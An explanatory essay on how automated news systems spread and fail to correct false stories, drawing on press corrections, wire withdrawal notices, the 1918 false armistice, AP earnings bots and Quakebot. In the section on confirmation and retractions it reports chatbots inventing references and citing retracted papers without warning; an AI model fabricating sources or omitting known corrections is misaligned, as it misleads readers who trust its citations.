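# What press corrections, wire-service standards and early media regulation offer automated news

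## How machines write and rank news, and how to judge a press rule

Automated news is news that software writes, summarises, selects or orders, with or without a human check before publication. The term covers a match report a program assembles from a table of results, a chatbot's answer to a question about this morning's election, and the order of stories in a phone's news feed. Any of these can spread false news. That problem is much older than computing, and the press has a long record of remedies for it. Wire services (agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters, which supply stories to many outlets) send withdrawal notices to tell subscribers to stop using a story and remove it. Newspapers publish corrections, stating what was wrong in an item and giving the right fact. In some countries, people named in a publication have a legal right of reply in its pages. Press councils, which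 publishers usually fund, judge complaints under a code of conduct. Broadcasters have at times had legal duties that never applied to print.

Editors and legislators made most of these rules for organisations in which a person chose each story and could later find out where it had gone. How well the rules suit software depends on how the software produces news and where mistakes can remain in it.

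### Three kinds of automated news

The simplest kind of news-writing program fills templates with data. Suppose a football league's data feed records a 3–1 home win. The program reads the teams, score and scorers, works out the margin, and follows rules that a journalist or programmer wrote in advance, such as using "beat" for a two-goal margin and "thrashed" for a five-goal margin. It inserts the names and numbers into prewritten sentences and sends the result to an editor or straight to the website. Such a program cannot make up a goalscorer. Its mistakes come from the feed or the rules, and it repeats them in every report that uses the same faulty data or rule. If somebody swaps the home and away scores in the feed, every report of a win that evening names the wrong winner.

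A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In training, software compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that followed in the text. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more likely. The finished model writes one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

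A newsroom might give such a model a finished article and ask for a summary in three bullet points. An AI assistant, a product that uses a language model to answer questions, often adds retrieval. It turns the question into a search, finds matching passages in an index of documents, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer, often with links. Mistakes can come from the documents, the model's weights, or the rewriting, as when the model describes a suspect as the culprit or presents last year's figure as this year's.

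A ranking system decides which stories a person sees and in what order, but doesn't write them. A typical system gathers a large pool of candidate stories and attaches signals to each, such as its age, its publisher, its clicks and shares so far, and its resemblance to what the person has read before. It uses these signals to predict how likely the person is to click or share, sorts the stories by those predictions, and applies any overriding rules, such as a block on certain sites. People's responses then become signals for the next round. Ranking can mislead people even when every story is accurate, for example by putting a two-year-old storm warning at the top of today's feed, where readers will take it as current.

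### Where a false story persists

In an invented example, the website of the *Eastmere Courier* reports at 9:00 a.m. that police have arrested the town's mayor for fraud. They have in fact arrested a building contractor with the same surname. At 9:40 the editor rewrites the article and puts a correction at the top. That is fast by newspaper standards, but the false version may already be in several places that the editor cannot reach.

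One is the retrieval index, where an AI company stored the article after its crawler, a program that copies web pages, visited the *Courier* at 9:10. The editor's change doesn't reach that copy until the crawler returns, which may be soon for a large news site and much later for a small one. In the meantime, anyone who asks the assistant about the mayor can get an answer that repeats the arrest and links to an article that no longer contains it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines how outdated documents can cause a model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given a correct one. The company can delete the entry or fetch the page again as soon as it learns of the mistake, but by then other sites will have rewritten the story, and the index may hold their versions alongside the corrected one.

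Whether a model chooses the corrected version from such a mixture depends a good deal on labelling. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) studied texts with formal corrections, including EU laws and internet standards. When five models received the erroneous and corrected versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version carried its date and the label of the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected one 99–100% of the time. If the same is true of news, a dated and labelled correction is far more likely than a silent rewrite to prevail over stray copies of the error.

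Giving a model more text does not make up for missing labels. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model on 100 questions, 74 of them about facts for which the retrieved text always held both an old statement and its replacement. When the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, the model answered a net ten fewer of those 74 questions correctly, and three fewer of the other 26. The researchers attribute the drop to the competing versions, but the losses are similar as shares of each group (about 14% and 12%), so the comparison does not show how much of the harm comes from the conflict.

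A false story can also persist in stored summaries. Generating text costs money, so a company may keep a summary and serve it again. The *Courier*'s site might hold three bullet points above the article, a news app might hold a morning digest, and an assistant with a memory feature might hold notes from an earlier conversation. None of these changes when the article does unless somebody has built a link to it. Such a link lets the affected summaries be deleted in seconds. If there isn't one, perhaps nobody knows which summaries drew on the false story.

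Generated text also becomes source material for more generated text. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) tested the effect of editing machine-written articles that repeated a false detail as an unresolved account. The edit replaced the detail with a vague reference, and two models, GLM and DeepSeek, then wrote new articles from the edited history. In one of the two samples, the false claim appeared without any rejection in 36 of 48 new articles, the same number as without the edit. This suggests that the detail reached the new articles by other routes.

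Ranking systems also use clicks and shares, and by 9:40 the false version has more of both than a story about a contractor ever will. A correction at the same web address benefits from that popularity, but a correction at a new address starts with none, while copies of the false version on other sites keep their lead. The system's operator can immediately demote or remove a single item, but the clicks remain in people's reading histories and continue to influence any model the operator has trained on them.

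The weights of a language model are the slowest to change. Months later an AI company gathers web text for its next model, including the false story, the rewrites and perhaps the correction. Training spreads their influence over all the weights, so there is no entry on the mayor to delete. One local story may leave no usable trace, but a widely copied one can. Gracia found about 12,200 retracted scientific papers in peS2o, a public training dataset, 79% of them with no mention of the retraction. The five models answered 59 questions about serious corrected errors without documents to consult. They gave the erroneous version in 45% of the answers that committed to one version, and only one of the 295 answers admitted ignorance. The study does not show that the wrong answers came from the datasets it measured, and a test for such a link found none.

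*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found a similar problem with retracted science. It tested three models on 161 high-profile articles retracted before October 2023, and the best model identified 29. Often the model's stated reason was that the title and abstract it was given contained no sign of a retraction. Software, like people, can easily miss a notice that is on a different page from the claim.

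Adding the truth to the training data also doesn't necessarily displace the falsehood. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies facts that change, such as who runs a company. A model's weights can hold both the older name and the newer one, and the model often gives the older one by default. Adding "As of 2024" to the question frequently brings out the newer name, and altering the activity in a single layer of the model flipped the outdated answer in 72–85% of cases. The Eastmere story is harder to correct because the mayor was never under arrest, so no date in the question will separate the false version from the true one. Researchers are also testing whether they can remove single claims from a trained model. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of a small open model, OLMO-3-7B-Instruct, that kept confidently repeating an invalidated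 finding. Until such methods are dependable, a company that wants a quick repair has to leave the weights unchanged and either supply a corrected document through retrieval or filter the answers.

### How many people get news through AI

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found in its *News Report 2026* (2026) that 21% of adults use AI tools for news. The survey covered 5,397 adults and asked about the past month, according to Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*. Among people aged 25 to 34 the share was 37%, and 13% of all respondents had used ChatGPT for news.

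Surveys by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, give lower figures. Its October study, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Argentina. YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each between 14 August and 28 September, according to fg-zettelkasten's reading notes on the study, also titled *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Simon (2026), a co-author of the study, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that in the six countries with earlier data, 9% now use AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that in its larger annual survey, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people called AI their main source.

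Much of the gap with Ofcom probably comes from differences in the questions. Asking about the past month catches more occasional users than asking about the past week, and Ofcom encourages respondents to think of news broadly, including news they came across by chance. Such chance encounters are common. Simon writes that 57% of respondents in the nine-country study had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine within the past week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. Many of these people would not describe themselves as getting news from AI.

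Ranking reaches far more people. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its main Digital News Report and found that social media and video networks had become the most widely used route to news. Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026) reports the figures as 54% for those networks and 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps. Ofcom estimates, cited by Ponsford, that British adults spend 72 minutes a day on news, including about 26 on search engines, aggregators, social and video platforms and AI tools, and eight on publishers' websites.

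### Newsrooms, AI companies and platforms

Press rules apply to organisations, and three kinds of organisation run this software. A newsroom that uses AI is still a publisher. If the *Courier*'s own program had written the arrest story, the editor would still have had editorial responsibility (the duty to answer for what the paper publishes), and the same corrections policy and libel law would have applied.

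An AI company that answers questions also produces the wording, but it typically has no editor read the answers, doesn't belong to a press council, and writes a new answer for each person. A platform that ranks other people's stories controls their prominence but doesn't change their wording, so a regulator can do little there with a rule about accurate sentences. Rules about balance or prominence, which come from broadcasting, suit such a platform better.

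Existing categories blur these differences. Ofcom defines online intermediaries as services that "facilitate the distribution of content from news publishers" and do not produce their own, and it counts AI tools among them. The definition suits a news feed but suits an assistant badly, because no publisher wrote the assistant's answer. A company can also rank and write on the same page, as Google does when it places a generated summary above its ranked list of links.

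### Five questions to put to a press rule

*Who answers for the item?* A rule needs a named person or company to receive complaints. In the Eastmere case, the mayor can call the *Courier*. If an assistant repeats the report of the arrest, those who might be responsible include the paper, the site that rewrote its story, the company that trained the model and the company that built the product.

A rule also does nothing until someone notices the mistake. Thousands of people read the same newspaper page, including some who know the people in the story, whereas only one person may see an assistant's answer. That person could compare it with the source, but few do so regularly. The Reuters Institute found that across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news and 4% say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, which is fewer than half of the users. *Unreliable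 AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British study by Ipsos for the Association of Online Publishers, in which 26% of ChatGPT users expected to click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary. The association has an interest in this finding because its members lose money when people do not click, but the two surveys point in the same direction. Chatbot users who do click are more likely than search or social media users to do so to verify the news, so some checking still happens.

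*Does the repair reach every copy and every reader?* These are separate tests. An AI company could remove a false report of the mayor's arrest from its index, summaries and rankings by noon, but people who asked about it at 9:15 could still believe it. A newspaper knows roughly who its readers are and can print the correction where they will look. An assistant could in principle do better, since its operator may have a record of who received which answer.

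News organizations may follow a press rule because a statute, a contract between a wire service and its subscribers, or the conditions of membership in a press council require it, or only because they want to keep a good reputation. The same text can have very different force depending on which of these applies. A voluntary code, for example, does not bind a company that never joined.

The last question is *how much the rule slows news or limits free speech*. The Reuters Institute notes that Google disables its AI summaries for certain news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows original reporting instead. People who search in the first hour lose the convenience of a summary but avoid its mistakes. Limits on speech can do more harm. Suppose the police really had arrested the mayor of Eastmere. If a rule made every index, summary and feed drop a story when the person named in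 it complained, he could have had a true report removed from all of them by midday.

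## The false armistice of 1918 and the wire services' withdrawal notice

On 7 November 1918, the American wire service United Press told its subscribers that the First World War had ended, four days before it did. Hundreds of newspapers picked up the story, and people filled the streets in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *The False WWI Armistice Report That Fooled America* (Klein, 2018) describes the celebrations and some of their victims, including four teenagers in New Castle, Pennsylvania, who died when a firework exploded inside its launching tube.

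Wire services have two main defences against such a disaster, and both failed that day. They confirm a story before sending it and withdraw it once they learn it is false.

### How United Press ended the war early

The mistake began when German headquarters announced by radio that its troops would cease fire at 3 p.m. (2 p.m. in France) so that a delegation could cross the front lines and hear the Allies' terms. The ceasefire covered only one sector, but according to The Baron's *Reuters and the False Armistice of 7 November 1918*, the message did not make that clear, and some officers who intercepted it thought it announced the end of the war.

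*G-2 Tracks Origins of the False Armistice (9 NOV 1918)* (Stewart, 2023) traces the rumour through Paris, using the report of an investigation by Lieutenant Colonel Cabot Ward of US Army intelligence. A newspaper editor telephoned French military intelligence with news of an armistice. The American liaison officer who answered told his colleagues, and the news spread by telephone to the Ministry of War and the American Embassy. By early afternoon the American consul-general was announcing it at a luncheon. A reporter who checked with several offices could have received several confirmations that all came from the same telephone call.

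Ward had heard the rumour that morning from an officer who called it "absolutely reliable and authentic". He knew the German delegation had left Berlin only the evening before, and he did not believe it could have crossed the ruined roads, met the French and signed. He asked French intelligence for confirmation, got none, and warned his commander that the information was dubious.

Roy Howard, the president of United Press, was in the port of Brest that day, waiting for a ship home. In the afternoon he met Admiral Henry Wilson, who commanded the American naval forces in France. Wilson had just received a message from the naval attaché in Paris saying that Germany had signed the armistice. He gave Howard a copy and permission to send it, and lent him an interpreter for the telegraph office.

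Several people could still have stopped the cable. The French censors should have read it first, but they were out in the streets celebrating the news, which Wilson had already given to the town, so the interpreter took the message straight to the transmission room. (American Heritage's *An Early Armistice* (2026) says instead that a censor in Brest passed it, assuming the story came from Paris.) United Press also required its foreign editor, William Philip Simms, to approve every cable from France. Simms was in Paris, and Howard added his name without asking him. The New York Sun's *A False Armistice*, which relies on the journalist A. J. Liebling, calls this a forgery, while American Heritage calls it a courtesy. The manager in New York assumed that Simms had checked the story. The American military censors there cleared the cable within three minutes because they assumed that the French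 censors had checked it.

Howard did try to confirm the news. An Army intelligence officer in Brest telephoned Paris for him but could not find anyone to verify it, and by then bells were already ringing in American cities.

He never apologised. In a statement printed in the Yorkville Enquirer (1918), he said he had spent the whole day trying to confirm the rumour and had no more reason to doubt Admiral Wilson's written bulletin than one from Marshal Foch, the Allied commander. This is a better defence than his rivals allowed, because Wilson was a senior official speaking on the record and publicly took responsibility. But Wilson had no first-hand knowledge of an armistice, and confirmation from a second official who had heard the same rumour would have added nothing. Foch's headquarters, where the Germans would have had to sign, could have settled the matter.

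The Associated Press (AP) could not confirm the story and refused to send it. At 3:35 p.m. it reported from Paris that four German officers with white flags were still on their way, in a dispatch that the Oklahoma City Times (1918) carried that day. When the AP denied the armistice, an angry mob attacked its New York offices, and crowds in Times Square tore up newspapers that carried the official denial. The agency later accused Howard of the "most flagrant and culpable act of public deception" in the history of news and called for his court-martial. The AP may have made an error of its own, as the International News Service, a competitor, complained that it had wrongly reported an order to cease firing on the afternoon of the 7th.

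### Seventeen minutes in London

The news was hard to withdraw. Howard sent New York a second, less confident cable, but according to American Heritage a Navy censor stopped it. United Press kept insisting that its story was true and suggested that the State Department's information was out of date.

In Britain the same rumour reached Reuters through a contact close to the American authorities in London. The Baron's *The press censors and the Reuter Armistice Bulletin of 7 November 1918* reports that at 3:58 p.m. Reuters sent the Press Association, which supplied mostly provincial newspapers, a one-sentence bulletin attributing the news to "official American Information". At 4:15 it sent another message: "Suppress message of signing armistice." In those 17 minutes the Press Association relayed the bulletin around the country, and some newspapers released it. Miners and dockers in South Wales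 stopped work, and one official estimated that the stoppage lost 50,000 tons of coal for export.

The order to suppress reached many newspapers in time, but it could not reach people who had heard the news from a neighbour. It also gave no reason, so editors who had already published knew to stop but could not explain why to their readers. The government considered prosecuting both agencies for spreading false reports, an offence that carried up to six months in prison. The Attorney-General only reprimanded them, partly because they had cancelled the story quickly.

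### The Associated Press and General Electric's taxes

Modern withdrawal notices serve the same purpose as the Reuters message of 1918, but usually include an explanation. In April 2011 an activist group, the Yes Men, imitated General Electric's press website at an address one letter away from the real one. They announced there that the company would give its entire $3.2 billion tax refund to the US Treasury. The AP reported this as news, and thirty-five minutes later sent its subscribers an "urgent kill", the trade's name for a withdrawal notice. In the notice, which Memmott quotes in *AP Kills Story Based On Fake Press Release About GE's Taxes*, the AP named the story, said it had withdrawn it, and explained that it was based on a press release that General Electric called a hoax.

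Such a notice is only an instruction, because the agency cannot delete the story from subscribers' computers. Editors at each newspaper or broadcaster have to find the story, stop using it, take down any published copy and decide what to tell the public. The AP's explanation at least gave them something to print.

The AP also failed to confirm that the press release was authentic. CJR's *The AP Falls For a Bogus Press Release* (2011) reports that the agency's business editor admitted it had not followed its own standards for doing so. A telephone call to the company would have been enough. The reasoning that Ward applied in 1918 might also have worked. Memmott notes that *The Washington Post* and ProPublica had reported the week before that General Electric was not getting a refund for 2010, so there was no $3.2 billion to give back.

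### Withdrawal as a code in the feed

Newsrooms now receive much of their wire copy as structured data, and agencies can send the instruction to withdraw a story in the same form. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), whose members include the main news agencies, maintains NewsML-G2, a standard for exchanging news between computers. Each item has a permanent identifier and a version number, so a later message can identify exactly which story it concerns. Each item also has a publication status, and the agency can add a signal explaining why it sent a new version.

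| Code | What the agency means | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|
| Status: usable | The item is cleared for use | May publish it, after any embargo has passed |
| Status: withheld | The item is on hold and may become usable later | Does not use it until further notice |
| Status: canceled | Nobody may ever use the item | Deletes it, in all versions, from all systems and archives |
| Signal: correction | This version corrects an earlier one | Replaces the earlier version |

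IPTC (2025) explains in its guidelines for the standard that the rule on canceled items is so drastic because a provider cannot physically delete what it has already transmitted, and often needs it deleted for copyright or serious legal reasons. IPTC's separate guide for recipients, *Receiving NewsML-G2*, covers the editorial note, a field in which the agency explains itself to journalists. Notes about withdrawals are typically for staff, not for publication. The German agency KNA, for example, provides for a long and a short note with each canceled item.

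If the AP had withdrawn the General Electric story this way, it would have sent a new version under the old identifier with the status "canceled". A subscriber's software could then have removed the story from the website before any editor read the note.

The standard has two weak points. An item with no status field counts as usable, so software that loses the field will treat a canceled story as good. The rules also mostly cover copies, with little on what readers should learn. IPTC's *Canceled* (2008), a definition apparently written for an earlier version of the format, required a publisher that had already used the item to withdraw or retract it at once, as far as legally necessary. IPTC's *Publishing Status (G2)* (2008), the vocabulary for the current format, defines the status only as meaning that the provider has canceled the item.

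### How many copies get repaired

The best public evidence on how subscribers handle corrections comes from an analysis by Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute. Its writer counted 149 corrections on the AP's website between 20 January and 19 February 2018, then searched other sites for the uncorrected versions. More than half of the 149 stories were still online in their original form, on sites including those of CBS News and the *Chicago Tribune*. The AP was publishing about 2,000 stories a day, so corrections were rare, at roughly one story in 400.

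Poynter illustrates the problem with a 2017 story in which the AP reported that attackers had beaten a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, to death. He had survived. The AP corrected the story after six days, but months later *The Seattle Times*, ABC News and Fox News still reported that he had died.

The share of subscribers who ignore corrections could be high or low, because the figure counts stories, not copies. A story with one stray copy on a small radio station's site presumably counts the same as a story that fifty newspapers left uncorrected. Poynter also does not explain how its writer searched. The analysis covers only corrections, and subscribers may well act faster on a withdrawal, particularly one with a legal threat behind it. Even then, copies can survive. Reuters took down a 2013 story about an Eritrean Olympian after Poynter asked about it, because the story rested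 on a single tweet from an unverified account, but a Yahoo site kept its copy.

John Daniszewski, then the AP's editor for standards, agreed that uncorrected errors were a problem. He told Poynter that the agency's duty is to issue corrections promptly and that subscribers are responsible for passing them on. That division of labour is reasonable in principle, but it relies on subscribers to fix errors they did not make and may never hear a complaint about.

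Poynter blames subscribers' practice of pasting the copy into their own publishing systems, where they can edit it freely but don't receive the agency's later changes. One remedy would be to embed wire stories the way websites embed videos, so that every reader sees the agency's current version. Daniszewski objected that subscribers could no longer adapt the text and that embedding would not help with print. With a "partial embed", subscribers could still edit the text, but would include a small piece of code that checks a central server and adds a notice if the agency has corrected the story. Poynter also suggests a button for reporting errors to the agency.

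### Confirmation by a language model

A language model asked about something it doesn't know can guess or decline to answer. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave three chatbots of the time the conclusions of 93 stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o invented a reference in 5 of 93 answers, Grok 3 in 15 and DeepSeek in 82.

The gap is wide enough to suggest that developers can do a good deal to reduce guessing, though some of the gap may reflect what each chatbot could look up. For breaking news, a system that declines to answer is safer, since a wrong answer about a death or an arrest does more harm than no answer.

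However, declining to guess would not have prevented the false armistice, because Howard had a written statement from an admiral. If someone had asked an AI assistant with retrieval that afternoon whether the war was over, it would have found the statement, the United Press story on hundreds of newspaper sites and descriptions of the crowds. It could then have given a false answer and cited credible sources for it.

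To apply the AP's rule, the software would have to count original sources instead of pages. NewsML-G2 has fields for the provider of a story and for the source of its information. A retrieval system could use them to group articles that come from the same report and treat each group as a single source. If all the articles about an armistice fell into one group, the assistant could attribute the claim to United Press and add that no other agency had confirmed it. Grouping is harder on the open web, where sites rewrite wire copy and drop the credit. Metadata also would not have shown that the embassy and the admiral were repeating the same rumour.

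### A canceled story inside an AI system

Suppose the AP sent out its General Electric story today and an AI company received it through a licensed feed. The company's software would split the text into passages and store them in its retrieval index. If it stored the AP's identifier with each passage, and with each summary generated from the story, it could delete them all within seconds of the cancellation.

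A company that collects the story by crawling newspaper websites is worse off, because it never receives the cancellation and those pages may not carry the AP's identifier. Some companies will have both licensed and crawled copies. For them, deleting the licensed copy could make matters worse, because the assistant would be left with only uncorrected copies.

Some existing terms for redistributing wire copy would suit AI companies well. In *technical questions regarding news api integration*, a post on a developер forum run by LSEG, which distributes Reuters news, a user paraphrases the feed's guide as requiring authorised redistributors to remove every version of a canceled item from websites, caches and other platforms. A retrieval index is much like a cache. But the duty binds only companies whose contracts contain it, and the user was asking whether they had understood the rule correctly.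 It is unclear whether any AI company's licence includes such a duty, or whether any AI product deletes stories when it receives a cancellation. The contracting parties could answer the first question by publishing the clause. Outsiders could test a product by asking it about a canceled story every few minutes after the notice.

A story can't be deleted from a model's weights in this way. *Unlearning* methods train a model further so that it stops producing particular material, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* tested them on 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. The researchers wrote two sets of questions about the same claims in different words, trained the model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both. With one method, the OLMo model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used in training but only from 85%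 to 78% on the others, which suggests it had mostly unlearned the wording. Another method worked much better on a Llama model, where the share on the other questions fell from 76% to 13%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also dropped from 65 to 51. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. For now, an AI company that tried to cancel a news story this way would risk leaving the claim in place or damaging the model.

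### Evidence from retracted papers

Retracted scientific papers are probably the closest equivalent to canceled news stories that researchers have used in any number to test AI systems. For *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari, Katsirea and two colleagues (2025) collected 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns, and asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

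Journals had also retracted all 93 of the stem-cell papers in the test by Yao and colleagues. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and pointed out the retraction in about 46 answers. Grok 3 used retracted papers 69 times, according to the study's table, and recognised 32 retractions. DeepSeek used only one, but it invented most of its references. The questions practically asked for the retracted paper by name, so it was reasonable for a model to find it, but the answer should have mentioned the retraction.

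Access to the web doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. The best, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools made for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper. The researchers suggest that several of these tools rely on their own databases, which do not regularly pick up new retractions. A newspaper site that never receives the AP's corrections has the same fault. The models in these three studies are all old, and newer ones may do better, but a new model cannot make up for a database that isn't kept up to date.

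*Dead Science Walking* proposes making such failures count against AI research systems. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) gives the score as

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{all papers cited as support})}$$

If a system cites 20 papers in support of its claims, and two of them are retracted but not flagged as such, it scores 0.9. Because retractions are rare, an ordinary system may score about 0.998 across the whole literature, so the test is informative only on disputed subjects where retractions cluster. Evaluators can compute the score because Retraction Watch and Crossref publish retraction data. A version for news would need a similar public register of withdrawn stories, but wire services send their notices to subscribers.

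An accidental result suggests that a notice might work better as part of the document itself. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, which found that models rarely recognise retracted papers from memory, also tested about 34,000 papers that were supposed to be sound. Three of these turned out to have been retracted and had "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles. Given the full texts, the three models recognised the retraction in eight of nine attempts, without needing to know about it beforehand.

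Science journals usually leave a retracted paper in place and mark it. The IPTC's canceled status removes the story, which makes sense for a newspaper that faces a libel suit, but it also removes the evidence that the story was false. For AI systems, it would often be better to replace the story with a short public notice at the same address, as informative as the AP's notice of 2011. Crawlers could collect the notice, and models could compare it with any surviving copies. Calling a story about General Electric's tax refund a hoax harms nobody, but the agency would have to word a notice carefully if the story falsely accused a private person, because repeating the accusation would publish it again.

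## Associated Press earnings stories and the Los Angeles Times earthquake robot

Withdrawal notices deal with a false story after publication. Newsrooms that let software write stories also had to decide how to check them before publication. The AP and the *Los Angeles Times* made that decision years before language models, when they used programs that filled in templates. Each applied its existing standards to the software, and each still published a conspicuous mistake.

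### From a company's results to the wire

Publicly traded American companies announce their earnings every quarter. Until 2014, AP reporters rewrote about 300 of these announcements a quarter as short news stories. In *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, Colford described the agency's plan to produce up to 4,400 a quarter with software from Automated Insights, a company in which the AP had invested.

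When a company announces its results, the data firm Zacks Investment Research enters the figures in a database. The software compares them with analysts' forecasts, picks the phrases that fit and produces a story of 150 to 300 words within seconds. The AP designed the structure of the stories with Automated Insights, and the copy follows the agency's style rules. A line at the end names the software company and the source of the data.

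The system is still running. In July, Associated Press' *Netflix Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026) reported a profit of 80 cents a share against a forecast of 79 cents, and said the results "topped Wall Street expectations". It also reported revenue of $12.56 billion against a forecast of $12.57 billion, which it said "did not meet Street forecasts". Both statements are true, but the revenue gap was less than 0.1%, and a reporter might well have written that revenue was in line with forecasts. A program that simply compares two numbers will report any shortfall as a miss unless somebody writes a rule for small gaps.

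At the launch in July 2014, AP staff checked every story before it went to subscribers. The AP planned to move to spot checks once the early problems had been dealt with. Some months later, Philana Patterson, the editor in charge, told White in *Automated earnings stories multiply* that testing had turned up "a fair number of errors", and that the AP had worked with its two suppliers to stop each kind from happening again. By then the system was producing more than 3,000 stories a quarter and had freed about a fifth of the time that staff used to spend on earnings reports. Editors could also take a company out of the automated system and assign a reporter when something unusual happened, such as a major bankruptcy.

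### Fewer errors, and one about Netflix

Patterson said the AP now made "far fewer errors" than when people wrote the reports. Poynter (2015) repeated the phrase from an Automated Insights press release. The claim is plausible, since a program doesn't get tired and mistype figures, but neither company published a count of errors before and after. It is also unclear whether Patterson meant the number of errors or the error rate. With ten times as many stories, the rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of wrong stories the same.

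Patterson added that almost the only remaining cause of errors was a wrong number entered at the start. A story about Netflix in July 2015 seems to have gone wrong in a related way. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* says the AP reported a profit of 6 cents a share, far below a forecast of 32 cents. The real forecast was about 4 cents, so Netflix had done better than expected. The company had recently split each of its shares into seven, and the story most likely compared profit per new share with a forecast for the old ones.

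Lou Ferrara, the AP's vice president for business news, did not yet know the cause when Splinter's reporter called. He said occasional errors were to be expected at up to 3,700 stories a quarter and that a bad number in the software was "no different than when a human makes an error". That seems too generous to the software. A business reporter who followed Netflix would probably have known about the split and wondered why profits had apparently come in 80% below forecasts. The AP could have got some of the same protection by holding any story with so large a gap until an editor had checked it. Spot checks are poor at catching this kind of mistake, because only a handful of companies split their shares in any quarter.

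Outlets including CNBC and the *Los Angeles Times* had carried the story, and most had changed it by the time Splinter published its article. Netflix shares rose sharply that evening anyway, as other news organisations had reported the results correctly.

Smaller companies don't have that protection. Simmons (2017) describes a study by Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu of 2,433 companies whose earnings the AP had never covered before automation. The companies' median market value was $250 million. The AP added them in stages from October 2014, so the researchers could compare companies that already had coverage with those still waiting for it. Once the stories began, trading in a company's shares in the two days around an earnings announcement rose by 11% on average. Investors could also buy or sell more shares without moving the price, and the researchers saw no sign of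 larger price swings.

The stories appeared hours after the companies' press releases and contained nothing that professional traders didn't already know. Blankespoor suspects that they reached casual investors who had never heard of these companies. If so, a false story about a small company could mislead the same people, with no competing report to correct it. The study did not test that, and deHaan stressed that the AP's data came from a reliable source that people had vetted.

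### A 1925 earthquake in the news of 2017

The *Los Angeles Times* program, Quakebot, works from emails that the US Geological Survey (USGS) sends when its sensors detect an earthquake. It extracts the magnitude, place, time and depth and checks whether the earthquake is big enough to report. In 2014 the threshold was magnitude 2.5 in Los Angeles County, 3.0 elsewhere in California, 4.5 in the rest of the United States and 6.0 abroad. If the earthquake qualifies, Quakebot can fill in a template, save the result as a draft in the newspaper's publishing system and alert the editors. An editor then decides whether to publish it.

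This arrangement worked well on 17 March 2014, when an earthquake woke Ken Schwencke, the journalist and programmer who wrote Quakebot. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014), he read the draft and published it, and the story was online three minutes after the quake, ahead of the *Los Angeles Daily News* and *LA Weekly*. The story gave the preliminary magnitude of 4.7, while the *Review* gave 4.4 the next day. Colleagues updated the story 85 times before the evening.

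On 21 June 2017 Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017) explains that researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the earthquake's location in the records, because scientists had found that the original was about six miles off. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the notification software misread the year of the revised record as 2025 and sent out an alert at 4:49 p.m., as if the earthquake were new.

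The alert was therefore dated eight years in the future. BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* reports that few news organisations reacted to it, for that very reason. Quakebot evidently had no rule that compared the date of the earthquake with the current date, although one line of code would have been enough:

$$\text{hold the story if } |\,t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{earthquake}}\,| > 1 \text{ hour}$$

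The newspaper's human check should have been the second safeguard. A spokesperson told iMediaEthics (2017) that an editor reviews each Quakebot story before publication, and that the stories rely on the USGS alone. Perhaps an editor did review this one, but the draft may not have included the year, which alerted other newsrooms to the error. The template's opening, at least in 2014, gave the day of the week and the time but not the year. The newspaper also posted what it later called "an automated tweet" about the earthquake, and it is unclear whether anyone saw it before it was posted.

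A second source would have helped too because, as with the false armistice, confirmation had to come from an independent source. The USGS website had the right year. An earthquake of that size would have shaken Los Angeles before the email arrived, but nobody on Twitter reported feeling one.

The correction was quick and unusually thorough. By 4:55 p.m., six minutes after the alert, the newspaper had added a note to the story that the report was wrong. It deleted the tweet and posted others explaining why, and by noon the next day it had added four more timed notes to the story as it learned about the cause. This let readers follow what had happened, which a silent deletion would have prevented.

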